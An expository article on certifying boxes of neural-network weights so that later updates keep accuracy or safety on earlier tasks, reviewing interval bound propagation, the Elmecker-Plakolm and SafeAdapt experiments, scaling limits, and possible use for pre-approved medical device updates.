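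For a single neuron, these ranges describe a real worst case. With more layers, interval bound propagation also includes combinations of values that no weight setting can produce. If a hidden value lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and a later neuron subtracts that value from itself, the result is always zero. Interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two copies of the value as independent. Interval bound propagation also finds the worst weights separately for each test input, although the model uses the same weights for all of them.

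More careful methods track some of these connections. Linear bound propagation, for example, replaces each constant limit with a sloping line. In Wicker and colleagues' aircraft collision tests, it took about five times as long as interval bound propagation.

### Finding the largest safe box

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest region that they can prove safe. They call a connected region T around θ a locally invariant domain if

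average error of model θ′ on the original task ≤ δ, for every θ′ in T.

With δ = 0.1, every model in the region must be at least 90 percent accurate. A region containing only θ satisfies this definition if the original model is accurate enough, but it doesn't allow any updates. A larger region allows a wider range of later updates.

Searching over regions of every shape is infeasible, so they use boxes, with separate lower and upper limits for each weight. They balance the size of the box against the requirement by combining them in one quantity,

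size of the box + λ(δ − proved error rate).

The search alternates between adjusting the limits to increase this quantity and adjusting λ. λ rises when the proved error rate is above δ, which pushes the box to shrink, and falls when the rate is below δ, which lets the box grow. The search uses the probability that the model gives to the correct label as a smooth substitute for accuracy, and a final check uses accuracy itself.

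A bigger box is not always more useful, because the search can gain volume by widening the intervals of weights that barely affect the output while leaving almost no room to change the weights a new task needs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and certify each one. When they later update the model, they can use whichever box gives the lowest loss on the new data.

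A small sample of the future data helps even more. In one test on MNIST, a network trained inside an ordinary box reached only 20 percent accuracy on its second task. Using future data to choose which 82.5 percent of the weights to freeze raised accuracy to 73 percent. The best result without future data was 39 percent.

### Correcting for a limited sample

The proof covers only the examples that the researchers run through the network. To extend it to new examples from the same source, they require the proved error rate on N examples to be at most

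δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

where β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 10,000 examples and β = 0.05, the correction is 1.2 percentage points, so a developer who wants to guarantee 90 percent accuracy has to prove 91.2 percent on the sample.

The developer has to choose the box without using these examples, as with the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound. The paper calls for held-out examples, but its pseudocode passes the same dataset to the training step and the box search. Certifying the finished box on fresh examples avoids this problem. Saving ten boxes instead of one raises the correction from 1.2 to 1.6 points.

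### Keeping later updates inside the box

A developer can easily keep the weights inside a certified box during training. If a weight's interval runs from 0.48 to 0.53 and training moves the weight to 0.60, the developer sets it back to 0.53. This step, called projection, works with any training method and any data, including data chosen to cause harm. To protect several earlier tasks, the developer keeps the weights inside the region where the boxes for those tasks overlap.

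Like a smoothing certificate, the box protects a model that a company hosts but not one that people can download, because anyone who downloads the model can skip the step that projects its weights back into the box.

### What the experiments certified

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the networks they used but do not count the free weights, so the counts below come from the networks' standard sizes.

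| Experiment | Part free to move | Approximate number of free weights |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST, digits in five pairs | whole network | at most 65,000 |
| Split-CIFAR, ten kinds of picture in five pairs | final layer of an 18-layer network | 5,130 with ten outputs |
| Hate-speech classification | one layer on top of a frozen language model | 6,100 for OpenAI's embedding model |
| Sentiment in several languages | one layer on top of a frozen language model | 9,200 for OpenAI's embedding model |

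For Split-CIFAR, the appendix describes the free part as a small multi-layer network instead of a single layer, so the true number may be higher.

In the Split-MNIST experiment, the network learned five pairs of digits one after another and was tested in three settings. In the easiest, it was given the pair each digit came from, and all the methods designed to prevent forgetting kept their accuracy on earlier pairs. In the other two, it had to work without that information, either choosing among all the digits seen so far or labeling each digit odd or even. Average accuracy in these two settings fell as the number of tasks grew. The certified method was competitive with methods that offer no guarantee. With 15,000 stored examples, it outperformed A-GEM, which also stores old data, at choosing among all the digits.

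On Split-CIFAR, the certified method was more accurate in practice than the alternatives at telling animals from vehicles. Its certified accuracy was lower than the alternatives' actual accuracy, which is normal for a worst-case bound. Choosing among all ten classes remained very hard for every method.

The classifier in the hate-speech test is the closest to a safety judge. An embedding model turns each comment into a list of numbers, and one trainable layer uses those numbers to label the comment as hateful or not. The researchers trained that layer on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and certified a box for its accuracy there, averaged over the two labels. They then updated the layer on each of five other hate-speech datasets while keeping it inside the box. In the paper's charts, certified accuracy on Jigsaw was below actual accuracy but often still substantial, and staying in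 the box sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new dataset.

In the sentiment experiment, the researchers trained a layer to label English text as negative, neutral or positive, then updated it on text in other languages. The certificates were again useful, and with some embedding models, accuracy on the new language was at least as high as in the comparison.

These comparisons make it hard to judge how much the box reduces performance. The hate-speech charts use M2-BERT's result as the baseline for every embedding model, and the sentiment charts use Voyage-3's. A stronger embedding model could beat the baseline even if the box made it considerably worse. A fairer test would update each model once with the box and once without it.

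The two language experiments are also the easiest case for interval bound propagation. With a single layer and fixed inputs, the range for each example is exact, so the bounds have almost none of the looseness they have in deep networks. Certifying the whole Split-MNIST network was a harder test. In a timing test on two MNIST tasks, finding a box took about 13 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for InterContiNet, an interval method from 2022.

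### SafeAdapt and policies with a finite number of states

In *SAFEADAPT* (April 2026), Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker apply the same kind of box to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. They certify that the program's policy, the network that chooses its actions, will still avoid unsafe actions in its original task after learning a new one.

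The method first lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe. In Frozen Lake, a small grid game, these are the squares next to a hole in the ice. The method then searches for a box of weights in which, at every point, the policy's most probable action is safe in all the listed states.

Here the smooth substitute is the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability exceeds M/(M + 1), the most probable action is safe. With two safe actions, for example, a total above two thirds means that at least one of them has a probability above one third, while all the unsafe actions together have less than one third.

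The table shows results for two Frozen Lake maps after the policy learned a second map with the holes in different places. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is an earlier method that penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the old task.

| Map and method | Listed states with a safe action, old map | Safe runs, old map | Success, new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, no protection | 88% | 10% | 100% |
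| 4 × 4, EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 × 4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, no protection | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, EWC | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The policy stayed safe on the smaller map without doing worse on the new task, but on the larger map it sometimes failed to learn the new task within the box.

The certificate covers the policy's safety on the old task but not its reward. In a second game, the policy had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. After learning a new layout, the SafeAdapt policy was still safe in every listed state of the old one, but its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91. The unprotected policy's reward fell to the same level. It also collected no poisoned apples on the old layout, although it would have chosen an unsafe action in some states it did not visit.

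The policy networks had about 5,600 weights for the 4 × 4 lake and 73,500 for the apple game, and all of them could vary. Anisimov and colleagues check every relevant state, so they need no correction for a limited sample. This depends on having a finite number of states and a rule that defines which actions are unsafe. Nobody could list a chat model's inputs this way, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁰³ different 20-token prompts.

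### Does the method suit arbitrarily large models?

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that their approach can accommodate foundation models of any size. They also acknowledge that the early layers of a deep enough network may end up effectively frozen, because uncertainty there grows at every later layer.

This could happen quickly in a simple stack of layers. Let each layer have 4,096 neurons with values of about 1 and weights of about 0.02. Interval bound propagation then multiplies an uncertainty by about 4,096 × 0.02, or 82, at each layer. Suppose the proof requires the final score to stay within ±1 of its original value, and only one layer's weights can change at a time.

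| Layer free to move | Largest change allowed per weight |
|---|---|
| Last | 0.00024 |
| One before the last | 0.000003 |
| Two before the last | 0.00000004 |
| Three before the last | 0.0000000004 |

Weights near 0.02 stored as 32-bit numbers can change only in steps of about 0.000000002, so a weight three layers before the last cannot change at all. Transformers have shortcut connections and rescaling steps, which would alter these numbers, but they also have dozens of layers.

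The basic method also assumes that each activation function always rises or always falls as its input grows. The SiLU function in Llama and Qwen models does neither, although Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that this requirement can be relaxed.

The claim about size is therefore correct in a limited sense. A box always exists for a model that meets the requirement, but in a large model the box may allow changes only near the output. In the language experiments, the researchers froze the embedding model and certified one small layer on top of it. The proof did not involve the frozen weights, so there could have been any number of them. This works for a developer who wants to update a classifier, but it gives no guarantee for customers who want to fine-tune the language model underneath.

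### Pre-approved updates to medical devices

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest medical devices as a future use. They cite principles for "predetermined change control plans" that the US Food and Drug Administration published in 2023 with the Canadian and British regulators. By their account, manufacturers can plan updates to a device's model, but only if they show beforehand that the updates will be safe. A manufacturer could submit a certified box with the original device and keep every later update inside the box.

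Such a certificate would put an upper bound on how much accuracy the device could lose on its original task, but a regulator would also need evidence that the device performs any new task well. Because the guarantee is based on a sample, a hospital with a different scanner or mix of patients would need new evidence.

If 5 percent of patients have a condition, a device could also miss all of them and still meet a certified accuracy of 90 percent. The manufacturer could avoid this by setting a separate requirement for each condition, but rare conditions provide few examples, and smaller samples need a larger correction. With 100 examples, the correction is 12 percentage points.
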